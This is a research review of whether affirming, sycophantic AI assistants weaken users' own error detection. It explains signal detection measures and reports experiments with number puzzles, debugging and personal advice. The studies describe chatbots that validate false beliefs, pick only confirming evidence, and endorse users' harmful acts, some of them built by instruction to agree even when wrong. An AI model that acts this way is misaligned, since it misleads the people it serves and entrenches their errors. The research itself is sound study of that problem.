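# Measuring whether affirming AI assistance erodes users' own error detection

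## What error detection is and how an assistant could weaken it

Error detection is the ability to tell faulty work, claims or reasoning from sound ones, including one's own. People who work with AI assistants now use software to help with this, and some of that software tends to agree with its users. It is hard to tell whether months of such agreement make people worse at finding errors by themselves, because people can do badly on a test for reasons other than lost ability.

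A shop manager plans to cut the price of a toy in December and to make the cut permanent if sales exceed November's. The plan is flawed because toy sales rise in December whatever the price. She asks an AI assistant to check the plan, adding that she thinks it is solid, and the assistant replies that it is sound. In January, she is in a meeting without the assistant when a colleague proposes to judge a new advertisement for running shoes by comparing January's sales with December's. This proposal has the same flaw, since people buy running shoes every January to keep their New Year's resolutions, but she does not object. She may have lost the ability to catch the mistake over the past year. She may also never have had that ability, or have been tired, or have come to believe, with the assistant's help, that such comparisons are fine.

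### Agreement, endorsement and flattery

The manager was using an affirming assistant, an AI that endorses the user's stated view or plan whether or not it is right. Researchers call the underlying tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user "sycophancy", but they define its scope differently. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits Sharma and colleagues with a popular definition, in which a language model favors responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, define it more broadly as excessive or uncritical validation of whatever the user asserts, whether a fact, a judgment or a feeling.

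Under the wider definition, the assistant does not have to be wrong, which affects what users can learn about it. If four in five of the manager's plans are good, an assistant that approves every plan is right four times in five. Its record looks decent to her, even though it cannot distinguish good plans from bad ones.

Three behaviours share one name. The easiest to define is agreement with a claim. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that repeats the 5 shows sycophantic agreement because the claim is false; if the claim were true, repeating it would be genuine agreement. Endorsement of an action is harder to define. "Go ahead and make the price cut permanent" is bad advice, but it contains no false statement that an experimenter could check against an answer key.

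Flattery is praise of the user or the user's work. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may disagree while praising too much, or agree without any praise. Most of the excessive praise in the paper's sample was for the user's output rather than the user. This makes praise and agreement harder to separate in practice, because a user who asked for a check will also hear a compliment like "this is a strong plan" as a verdict.

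Experimenters usually produce an affirming assistant by instruction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), the most extreme version was told to take a user's stated answer and "agree with it and reinforce it, even if you have doubts", and to back down whenever the user objected. It was also told to make the user feel confident, so it combined agreement with reassurance. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) separated the two more by giving an affirming, a neutral and a challenging assistant identical instructions on tone and format and varying only how each responded to the user's views. The neutral assistant presented several perspectives without taking a side. A comparison like this is nearly essential for studying lost error detection, because comparing an affirming assistant with no assistant mixes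 the effect of agreement with the effect of having help.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

A measure of error detection has to count false alarms as well as caught errors, because someone who calls every plan flawed will catch every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, uses a rate for each. The hit rate is the share of real errors that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the person wrongly flags. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, list factory inspection, medical diagnosis and jury verdicts among the theory's uses. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formulas to people who check AI-assisted work.

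The theory starts from the assumption that every case gives the person looking at it some impression of wrongness. Flawed cases give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the person flags a case when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. In plain terms it is how well the person separates errors from sound cases. The criterion, written c, is where the threshold sits, or how much evidence the person wants before calling something an error. Both come from the same two rates:

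d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell errors from sound work. A c of 0 means they favour neither answer, and a positive c means they are reluctant to call anything an error.

Suppose the manager reviews 200 plans. Half are sound, and each of the others contains a seeded error, a known error that testers plant in material they have already checked. She flags 84 of the flawed plans and 16 of the sound ones. A year later, on an equally hard test, she flags only 69 of the flawed plans. This 15 percentage point drop in her hit rate could have two quite different causes.

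| | Flawed plans flagged, of 100 | Sound plans flagged, of 100 | d′ | c | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| A year later, if sensitivity fell | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
| A year later, if only the criterion moved | 69 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 81% |

If she now also flags 31 sound plans, her d′ has halved, meaning she is worse at telling flawed plans from sound ones. If she instead flags only 7 sound plans, she distinguishes them as well as before and has only become less willing to object. Counting only the errors she catches would not separate these two cases. A manager whose sensitivity fell needs practice or teaching, while one whose criterion moved may only need to hear that errors are more common or more serious than she thinks.

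Quality inspectors in factories often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion, not in sensitivity. Remedies aimed at the criterion would fail if the cause were reduced sensitivity.

Overall accuracy can also hide differences in how many errors people miss. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, a person has a hit rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. With equal numbers of flawed and sound cases, that person and the manager with the stricter criterion are both right 81% of the time, but the person misses about 7 errors in 100 and the manager about 31. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about people who decide with AI support, where two designs can yield equal performance but very different patterns of error.

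The formulas are less reliable for short tests. A person who finds all ten seeded errors has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The common correction adds half a hit and one trial, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The resulting d′ depends substantially on the correction, so a study with ten errors per person can reveal little about any one person.

The formula for d′ also assumes that people's impressions of flawed cases vary as much as their impressions of sound ones. An experimenter can't check this from yes-or-no answers, but can if people rate how sure they are that each plan is flawed. The same ratings can be used to measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Someone who is 90% sure across many verdicts but right in 70% of them is overconfident, whatever her d′.

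### Lost practice

When an assistant checks a person's work, the person has fewer chances to check it themselves. This happens whether or not the assistant agrees with the person.

The argument predates chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial plant operators. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something unusual has gone wrong, but automation removes the routine work through which operators used to develop their skill. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and Bainbridge argued that even experienced operators may become inexperienced after monitoring for long enough.

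She made a similar argument about thinking skills. People retrieve knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they build this working knowledge only by applying it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Classroom instruction without practical exercises is not a substitute. She proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. She ended the discussion by suggesting that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the largest investment in training.

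*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organization that decides how much practice its human checkers should keep up. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organization with a highly informative automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works. Human skill adds so little during that time that the organization stops routine practice, and it detects only 21.5% of errors when the checker first fails. An organization with a less informative checker detects 86.8% while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures follow from parameters Gan and Gan chose, not from measurements of a real organization, but they illustrate how lost practice can be a bigger problem with a better assistant.

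An affirming assistant may weaken error detection less than other assistants do, because the user has to form a view before the assistant can agree with it, and forming a view gives the user some practice. That protection disappears once the user starts bringing half-finished plans and expecting the assistant to check them.

### False confirmation

The other route to harm does depend on agreement. When the assistant told the manager that her plan was sound, it replaced a signal that she was wrong with a signal that she was right. A neutral assistant might have mentioned Christmas, which would have given her a fresh example of a seasonal effect to remember in January. Du and colleagues warn that sycophancy can reinforce existing beliefs and reduce the opportunities for correction. In Bainbridge's terms, the manager still uses her knowledge but gets false feedback on it.

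Later events sometimes reveal an error that the assistant left uncorrected. Here they would not, or not soon, because sales do go up in December and she will read the rise as success.

False confirmation could show up in a test in more than one way. The simplest is a shift of criterion. How much evidence a person ought to want before objecting depends on how common errors are and on what the two kinds of mistake cost. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule for the best threshold, β:

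β = (share of sound cases ÷ share of flawed cases) × (stakes on a sound case ÷ stakes on a flawed case)

The stakes on a flawed case are the value of catching it plus the harm of missing it; those on a sound case are the value of passing it plus the harm of a false alarm. If the stakes on a flawed plan are four times as high and the manager believes that one plan in five is flawed, the stakes cancel the four to one odds against an error, so β is 1 and her best criterion c is 0. If months of approval then persuade her that only one plan in twelve is flawed, β rises to 11 ÷ 4, or 2.75. In this model c equals the natural logarithm of β, divided by d′, so with d′ still at 2 her best criterion is about 0.5. The number of errors she catches falls from 84 to 69, as in the table. Her ability hasn't changed, and she is acting sensibly on a false belief about how often plans go wrong.

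Sensitivity could also fall. If an assistant tells a user that a before-and-after comparison across Christmas is valid, she may remember it as an example of good reasoning, and the next such comparison will look sounder to her. The damage would probably be limited to the kinds of error the assistant had approved, so an average over all kinds of error could hide it.

False confirmation could also raise confidence without changing d′ or the criterion, so a study needs to ask people how sure they are. Confidence matters outside the test too, because people who feel sure have less reason to check again or ask someone else.

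Lost practice and false confirmation therefore lead to different predictions. If lost practice causes the harm, error detection should decline about as much in people who had accurate help as in people who had affirming help, or more. If false confirmation causes it, the decline should be larger with the affirming assistant and concentrated on matters where the user was wrong and the assistant agreed.

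### Complacency and bias while the aid is on

Human-factors researchers have long studied the related problem of how people check an aid while they are still using it. Automation complacency means checking an aid's work too little because it is usually right. Automation bias means following an aid's wrong advice or missing what it fails to flag. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It attributed both problems largely to attention and found them in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions did not prevent it.

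Later evidence from medicine supports this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Telling users that their assistant tends to agree with them is therefore a doubtful safeguard, though the older experiments tested alarms and decision aids, not conversation.

Automation-bias experiments are also an imperfect fit for an affirming assistant because the wrong answer comes from a different source. In the usual experiment, the aid gives a wrong answer and the person abandons a better one. An affirming assistant endorses the user's own answer, so the user can miss an error just by no longer looking for it, without deferring to the assistant. This resembles the case of an aid that fails to flag a problem, but being told that a plan is sound is more reassuring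 than not hearing an alarm.

Complacency and automation bias describe how people behave while using an aid, not a loss of ability. A person who defers to the aid all day may still check perfectly well once it is gone.

### Why a low unaided score need not mean deskilling

To find out, testers have to measure unaided performance, which is how well the manager does on new cases with the assistant and any equivalent switched off. If the manager's d′ on these cases falls from 2 to 1, one explanation is deskilling, which means losing an ability rather than never acquiring it. Several other things can also lower d′.

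She may be trying less. People used to help may not try hard on a test that seems artificial. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists insufficient attention, motivation and training as separate factors that impair detection. Fatigue has a similar effect. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Rewarding accuracy or testing her when she is rested should restore much of a score lowered by reduced effort or tiredness, but not one lowered by a loss of ability.

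Detection may also fall because the cases are harder. In the best-known medical evidence, colonoscopists' unaided detection fell after AI arrived in their clinics, which Gan and Gan say could reflect effort or the mix of patients as well as skill. Seeded errors help because testers can match their difficulty from one test to the next. Planting them in live work is harder to justify. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

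A beginner who has always had an assistant may score badly because they never learned to detect errors, rather than because they lost the skill. Bainbridge worried about a similar problem in automated plants, where the first operators relied on skills they had learned from manual operation and later generations could not be expected to have them. Lost skill and failure to learn may look the same to an employer, but they require different evidence. Showing deskilling requires a score from before the user had the assistant, while showing a failure to learn requires a comparison with similar beginners who trained without one.

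People tested on the same day they lose the assistant may still be following habits they formed while using it, and those habits could lower their scores. A delayed test, given days or months after they last used the assistant, gives the habits time to fade. But it also gives people time to recover through ordinary practice, so a researcher who waits too long may miss a real loss of skill.

When a whole workplace adopts an assistant at once, its effects get mixed up with those of anything else that changes that year. A stepped-wedge trial gives every group the tool, but at different times in a randomized order, so for most of the trial some groups have it while others are still waiting. If everyone gets harder cases in March, that affects groups both with and without the tool. Such a trial can show that the tool lowered unaided scores, but the researchers would still have to work out whether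 people had lost the ability or stopped making the effort.

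## Two experiments in which a chatbot confirms a mistaken idea

A quick way to study false confirmation is to give people a problem with a known answer, have a chatbot agree with their wrong guesses, and count how many correct themselves. Two recent experiments did this, one with a five-minute number puzzle and the other with faulty computer programs that students had to repair. In both, people kept more of their mistakes when the chatbot agreed with them, but neither experiment tested the same people afterward without the chatbot.

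### A puzzle about three numbers

The puzzle comes from Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 obeyed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down further sets of three numbers, and after each one Wason told them whether it obeyed the rule. They announced their answer once they felt highly confident. The rule was only that the numbers go up. Six students got it right the first time. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, nearly always one that was too narrow, such as "up in twos", and one never announced a rule.

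Most of those who went wrong had tried sets that fitted their own guess. Someone who suspects "up in twos" tries 8-10-12 and is encouraged to hear that it fits the rule, although it would fit both the guess and the true rule. A "no" can be just as unhelpful. Someone who tries 6-4-2 learns that it breaks the rule, but it breaks "up in twos" as well. Wason pointed out that only a set that fits the true rule and breaks the guess, such as 1-2-10, can eliminate a guess that is too narrow. The students who succeeded at once had tried eight sets on average, while those who began with a wrong announcement had tried fewer than four.

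Psychologists call this habit of testing cases that fit one's guess a positive test strategy. It works well in some settings, such as when what a person is looking for is rare. It misleads when the guess covers only part of the truth, because every test then comes back positive.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had a chatbot choose the examples. In their version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants saw 2-4-6, typed their guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then showed them two more sets, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. They could not test sets of their own.

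Batista and Griffiths assigned each participant to one of five chatbots:

- The confirming chatbot chose sets that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule. If the guess was "goes up by two", it might show 8-10-12.
- The disconfirming chatbot chose sets that obeyed the true rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14.
- The random chatbot ignored the guess and took its sets from a prepared list of random even numbers.
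- The default chatbot ran the game with no instructions about which sets to choose.
- The agreeable chatbot had instructions to validate the participant's thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent and correct. It too had no instructions about the sets.

The confirming chatbot supported the mistaken idea using only genuine examples, so any harm it did came from the examples it left out.

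### How true examples can entrench a wrong rule

Batista and Griffiths derived their predictions from a model of a perfectly rational user. This user gives each candidate rule a probability. When a new example arrives, she multiplies each rule's probability by the chance of seeing that example if the rule were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, which they write as

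p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

where h is a candidate rule, d₀ is the first example and d₁ is the next.

The user tells the chatbot one rule, h*, which she picks with a probability equal to her belief in it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its next example from the world. As these examples accumulate, her belief moves toward the rule whose predictions best match the world. If the true rule is among her candidates, she ends up almost certain of it. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its example from the cases that h* predicts. The user does not know this, so she updates as if the example had come from the world.

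Suppose a wrong rule fits 10 sets of numbers, and the true rule fits those 10 and 90 more. Under either rule, every set that fits is equally likely to come up. Each of the 10 shared sets then has a probability of 1 in 10 under the wrong rule and 1 in 100 under the true one, so seeing one multiplies the odds for the wrong rule by 10. This would be good reasoning if the examples were drawn at random from the sets that fit the true rule, because only a tenth of them would be among the shared 10. Any of the other 90 would refute the wrong rule.

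In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users who consider the two rules equally likely, half tell a sycophantic chatbot the wrong rule and half tell it the true one. The chatbot gives each user one example that fits the rule they stated.

| Rule the user states | Users | Example the chatbot gives | Belief in the wrong rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 500 | One of the 10 shared sets | 91% |
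| True | 50 | One of the 10 shared sets | 91% |
| True | 450 | One of the other 90 sets | 0% |

Average belief in the wrong rule is 550 × 91% ÷ 1,000, or 50%, the same as at the start, but every user is now much surer than before. With an unbiased chatbot, 900 of the 1,000 users would see one of the other 90 sets, and average belief in the wrong rule would fall to 9%.

The average stays put for any number of rules and any starting beliefs. To find how likely the user is to receive a particular example, one adds up its probability under every rule she might have stated, weighted by her belief in each. That sum is also the quantity by which Bayes' rule divides when it rescales, so the two cancel and leave

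average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The same holds in every later round, but individual users keep becoming more confident. A user who states the wrong rule a second time gets another of the 10 shared sets, which raises her odds on that rule to 100 to 1 and her belief in it to 99%. In the long run, the share of users who become certain of the wrong rule equals the probability they gave it at the start, which here is half.

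The assistant could mislead the manager with the December price cut without telling her anything false. If she asks for cases that support her plan, it can list shops that cut a price and then sold more. She needs to see Decembers in which sales rose without a price cut, but those do not fit her request.

The argument assumes that the user doesn't know how the chatbot chooses its sets. If she knew that it showed only sets that fit her guess, she would expect a fitting set whichever rule was true, and seeing one would not change her odds. The argument also assumes that people treat a fitting example as better evidence for a narrow rule than for a broad one. Someone who only crosses off the rules that an example breaks would learn nothing from 8-10-12, so they would not become more confident.

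Many real users have heard that chatbots tend to agree with people, so they fall somewhere between ignorance and full knowledge of this tendency. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated both naive and suspicious users. In each of 100 rounds, the simulated user gave an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and the chatbot reported one of two pieces of evidence. With a set probability, it chose the evidence to support the user's opinion, and otherwise it chose at random. The higher this probability, the greater the number of naive users who became at least 99% sure of the false answer, even when the chatbot could report only true evidence.

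Suspicious users knew the chatbot's strategy and estimated from its replies how often it was using it. They went wrong much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. True evidence that the chatbot had selected misled them more than evidence it had invented. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selection is harder for users to detect. So a warning should help, but in this model even a perfect reasoner can't fully correct for an agreeable source.

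### What the participants concluded

Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online. Of these, 504 gave a final rule and 512 gave a final confidence rating.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw confirming examples became more confident, while those who saw disconfirming ones became much less confident. The gap was almost as large among people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell 15.8 points with the disconfirming one.

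The evidence on discovery is more mixed. The often-quoted fivefold gap in discovery rates is between the random chatbot (29.5%) and the default one (5.9%). That gap is statistically solid, but Batista and Griffiths had not planned the comparison. They had planned to compare the confirming chatbot with the disconfirming one, and that gap was 5.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = .143). The discovery rate was 8.2 points lower with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one, a difference that was barely significant on a one-sided test.

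The unplanned comparison is arguably the better test of the theory, because the theory's unbiased chatbot draws examples without regard to the user's guess, as the random chatbot did. The disconfirming chatbot was also biased, but against the user's guess. It may have helped less because its sets could rule out one guess while suggesting another. The set 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by two" but still rises in equal steps, whereas a random set like 18-4-10 rules out both patterns.

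More people dropped out of the random condition, which might have inflated its discovery rate. Final ratings were missing for 16.1% of participants there and 1.8% in the confirming condition. If a similar share had left the random condition before giving a rule, and would all have failed to discover the correct one, its discovery rate would drop from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default chatbot's rate.

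For error detection, the 57-point fall in confidence may matter more than the discovery rate. More than two thirds of the people with the random chatbot failed to find the rule, but many of them seem to have detected that their own rule was wrong. The puzzle doesn't measure false alarms, though, so it can't show whether people would have kept their confidence in a correct rule.

The agreeable chatbot is the closest of the five to an affirming assistant. 11.8% of its users found the rule, about twice the default chatbot's rate, but so few users in either group succeeded that the difference may be due to chance. At least in this puzzle, warm praise did no obvious harm beyond that caused by the choice of examples.

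Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot suppressed discovery and raised confidence about as much as the confirming one. Their statistical support for this comparison is loose, because they counted two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, which is twice the default chatbot's entire rate. A safer conclusion is that the default chatbot, which had no instruction to agree, left people slightly surer of rules that were nearly always wrong.

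Why it did so is uncertain. The model may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it, or training on human ratings may have made it tend to agree. Language models also have trouble with this kind of puzzle. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had models play 1,200 rule-discovery games, and models that mostly tested cases fitting their own guess were much less likely to find the rule. A default chatbot may therefore offer confirming examples partly because, like Wason's students, it mostly looks for evidence that fits a guess.

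### Debugging with a tutor that agrees

The second experiment used tasks closer to those people bring to an assistant. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 undergraduates at one university who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student had to improve two short programs that trained models, one to identify people with high incomes and the other to identify good wines.

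Bo and colleagues planted four errors in each program. In the income data, for example, one group outnumbered the other ten to one. A model trained on such data can look accurate while missing most of the high earners it is meant to find. In the wine data, one measurement had values about a million times larger than another's, so the program needed to put them on a common scale.

Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Bo and colleagues varied the order and which chatbot went with which program. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They then rated twelve statements about it, half of them true, on a scale from −100 (sure it is false) to 100 (sure it is true). After working with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes, they rated the same statements again.

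### Making the chatbots differ only over mistakes

In an experiment about uncorrected errors, the chatbots should behave as similarly as possible when the user is right. To achieve this, Bo and colleagues used an extra language model that the students never saw. It read each question, the conversation so far, and a guide to the program that listed the planted errors and some mistaken ideas students were likely to have. It then wrote one list of what the student probably believed and another of what the student had probably misunderstood.

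A student might ask how to fix underfitting (a model too simple for its data) in the income program when the actual fault was overfitting (a model so complex that it had learned the quirks of its training examples). The extra model would record this as a misunderstanding. If a question revealed no misunderstanding, the extra model left the second list empty.

Both chatbots received the two lists but not the guide. The highly sycophantic one had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even if they were flawed, supply code that fitted them and never hint at a better answer. The other had no instructions about agreement. Bo and colleagues had found that the underlying model, GPT-4.1, tended to correct misconceptions without being told to once it had a list of them.

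They checked the result on 160 questions based on real ones from a pilot study. For the 80 questions that contained a misconception, a language model judge rated the highly sycophantic chatbot more validating in 90% of cases, and the other chatbot more accurate in 68% and less accurate in 23%. For the 80 questions without a misconception, the judge's ratings showed no significant difference in validation or accuracy. But a human annotator who checked a small sample of these rated the highly sycophantic chatbot more validating 63% of the time and the other 3%. So the method equalized accuracy better than tone, and some extra affirmation remained even when the student had made no mistake.

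The technique is still useful for studying lost error detection because both groups get help, and that help differs mainly where the user is wrong. However, the experimenter must know the right answers in advance, so the method only works on material with known or planted errors.

### Misconceptions, repairs and reliance

Bo and colleagues scored each repaired program by F1, which combines the share of relevant cases the model finds (high earners, for example) with the share of its picks that are correct. With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved 49% of the improvement that fixing all the errors would bring. With the highly sycophantic one, they achieved 5%, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, and some almost certainly made the program worse.

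Students' ratings of the twelve statements showed that the less sycophantic chatbot moved initially wrong beliefs significantly toward the truth, while the highly sycophantic one did not. Neither chatbot significantly changed beliefs that had been right. This pattern would be expected from false confirmation, but the design made it likely because the chatbots were set up to differ mainly when the student was wrong.

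Bo and colleagues describe the result as reinforcement of misconceptions. Their data more directly show a failure to correct misconceptions, since confidence in wrong beliefs did not significantly rise with the highly sycophantic chatbot. The difference matters for learners because a student who becomes surer of a misconception is harder to teach than one who merely keeps it.

The number of correct beliefs did not depend significantly on the chatbot either, but how strongly students leaned toward the right answers did differ between chatbots. With 24 students and twelve statements, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in the number of correct beliefs.

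Bo and colleagues also measured over-reliance, which they defined as a student following a chatbot's recommendation and making a change to the code that was wrong in principle. Over-reliance took up 47.4% of the work with the highly sycophantic chatbot and 3% with the other. The paper's opening diagram labels these figures as shares of interactions, but the text defines the measure as a share of working time.

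The gap is striking, but it does not show that agreement made students more gullible. They relied on the two chatbots to a similar extent and included misconceptions in a similar share of their questions, but the highly sycophantic chatbot gave them far more bad advice to follow. Testing whether it also weakened their checking would require comparing how often students rejected bad advice from each chatbot, which would be difficult because the less sycophantic one gave so little of it.

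One student asked the highly sycophantic chatbot about a supposed fault in the wine program. The chatbot confirmed the fault and provided code that had nothing to do with the real errors. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying to get the code to run. Afterwards, the student said, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

Correction did not always work. Another student, using the less sycophantic chatbot, believed the income model could not be overfitting because it had only six inputs. The chatbot explained why this was wrong, but the student ignored the explanation and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating.

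### Why few students noticed

In interviews afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) did not identify the difference in agreement. Twelve had noticed no difference, and the other five mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they gave the less sycophantic one higher marks for suggesting alternative ideas and thought the program had improved more with it.

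Some students blamed the highly sycophantic chatbot's shortcomings on how it had been questioned. One thought the session had gone badly because of poor questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked for any. A user who reasons like this may come to doubt her own skill with chatbots but not the advice they give.

Bo and colleagues say that using the assistant for longer than fifteen minutes might have revealed more. But repeated use may not be enough to judge an assistant without some outside check on its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions in turn with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to trust the accurate assistant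 more, following it 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one.

The assistant in that experiment argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, so it didn't necessarily agree with the user. An affirming assistant's mistakes should be even harder to notice, because the user already finds its answer plausible. The rational user in Batista and Griffiths's model likewise can't discover how the chatbot picks its examples unless she gets evidence from another source.

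### Was the agreement realistic?

Both experiments relied partly on engineered behavior, and Bo and colleagues engineered both of the chatbots they compared. The highly sycophantic chatbot was instructed never to disagree, as few commercial assistants are. The less sycophantic one had a list of the student's misconceptions, drawn up by a model that had seen the answers, so it was probably better at correcting students than an ordinary assistant would be. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the effect. The study included no ordinary chatbot or unaided group for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the gap between 49% and 5% came from harm done by agreement and how much from unusually well-informed correction.

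They also encouraged students to open with their own hypotheses. In the pilot study, people who asked something like "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed little of what they believed, and the two chatbots then behaved much alike. This suggests that users could take the easy precaution of asking for a check before giving an opinion, and that people who normally ask open questions would suffer less than these students did.

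Testing the default chatbot in the number puzzle partly addresses the concern about artificiality, as does a study of an unmodified GPT-4o. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by their usefulness for survival in an imagined emergency, first alone and then with the chatbot. When a person's own ranking contained more wrongly chosen items, so did the chatbot's advice. When the chatbot repeated more of a person's errors, that person's final ranking tended to be worse.

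The researchers did not assign participants to make those errors, so the link could partly reflect harder scenarios or weaker participants. Koyuturk and colleagues add that the chatbot may have repeated items because they were already in the conversation, rather than from a tendency to please. The effect on the user is much the same either way, but training a model to agree less readily might not remove it.

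Conlon and Schwardmann found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that advice can be measurably sycophantic and still move people away from their initial leanings on average. The most harmful chatbots in the two experiments withheld all contrary evidence, whereas an assistant can flatter its user and still mention a consideration she had overlooked.

### From a false belief to a lost skill

Participants in the number puzzle gave their final answer moments after the chatbot's last example, and half finished the whole study within 5.4 minutes. Bo and colleagues' students rated the same twelve statements about the same program as before, so they could do well by remembering what the chatbot had told them. Neither result measures unaided performance on new cases.

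The Bayesian argument gives no reason to expect a loss of skill, either, because the misled user reasons as well at the end as at the beginning. Even when she is 99% sure of the wrong rule, one example from the other 90 sets reduces her belief in it to zero. If real users were like her, the harm would disappear as soon as they saw evidence the assistant had not chosen.

The student who dismissed a correct explanation of overfitting shows that real users can be more stubborn. They may also pick up a habit, such as looking only for supporting evidence, and carry it over to the next problem. A follow-up to either experiment could test for this by switching the chatbot off and giving everyone a new puzzle or a new faulty program. If users of the confirming chatbot then tested their guesses less thoroughly than people who had seen random examples, the harm would extend beyond the one rule they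 got wrong.

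## Personal advice from an affirming chatbot, over one conversation and three weeks

The longest randomized trial of an affirming chatbot so far seems to have lasted three weeks. It dealt with personal advice, such as whether to end a friendship. Such questions rarely have a known correct answer, so researchers tend to measure how sure people are that they acted well, rather than whether they did. The trial followed several experiments in which people had a single conversation about a quarrel.

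### How often chatbots take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. One set of prompts consisted of 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The posts were chosen because readers had voted against the writer, so the human endorsement rate was 0%. The models endorsed the writer in 51% of these posts. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

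In the headline result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a gap in percentage points, since a relative increase from 0% would be undefined. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of actions in ordinary requests for advice, compared with 39% for humans. The rate counts only replies that took a clear side, which the typical model did for just 885 of the 3,027 requests.

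Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, submitted both sides of the same quarrels to test whether models distinguish good conduct from bad, which posts whose writers were all in the wrong can't show. A model that clears both parties is siding with whoever asks. DeepSeek cleared both parties in 82.3% of quarrels through its programming interface, but in 43.0% through its consumer app. ChatGPT, by contrast, cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in its app. Across four measures combined, including softened criticism, the apps for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all more sycophantic than the programming interfaces. Researchers mostly test models through those interfaces, so they may underestimate how sycophantic the apps are.

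Conlon and Schwardmann queried 102 models, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026, and every one gave more points in favor of the user's initial leaning than against it. They found no trend in this imbalance by release date.

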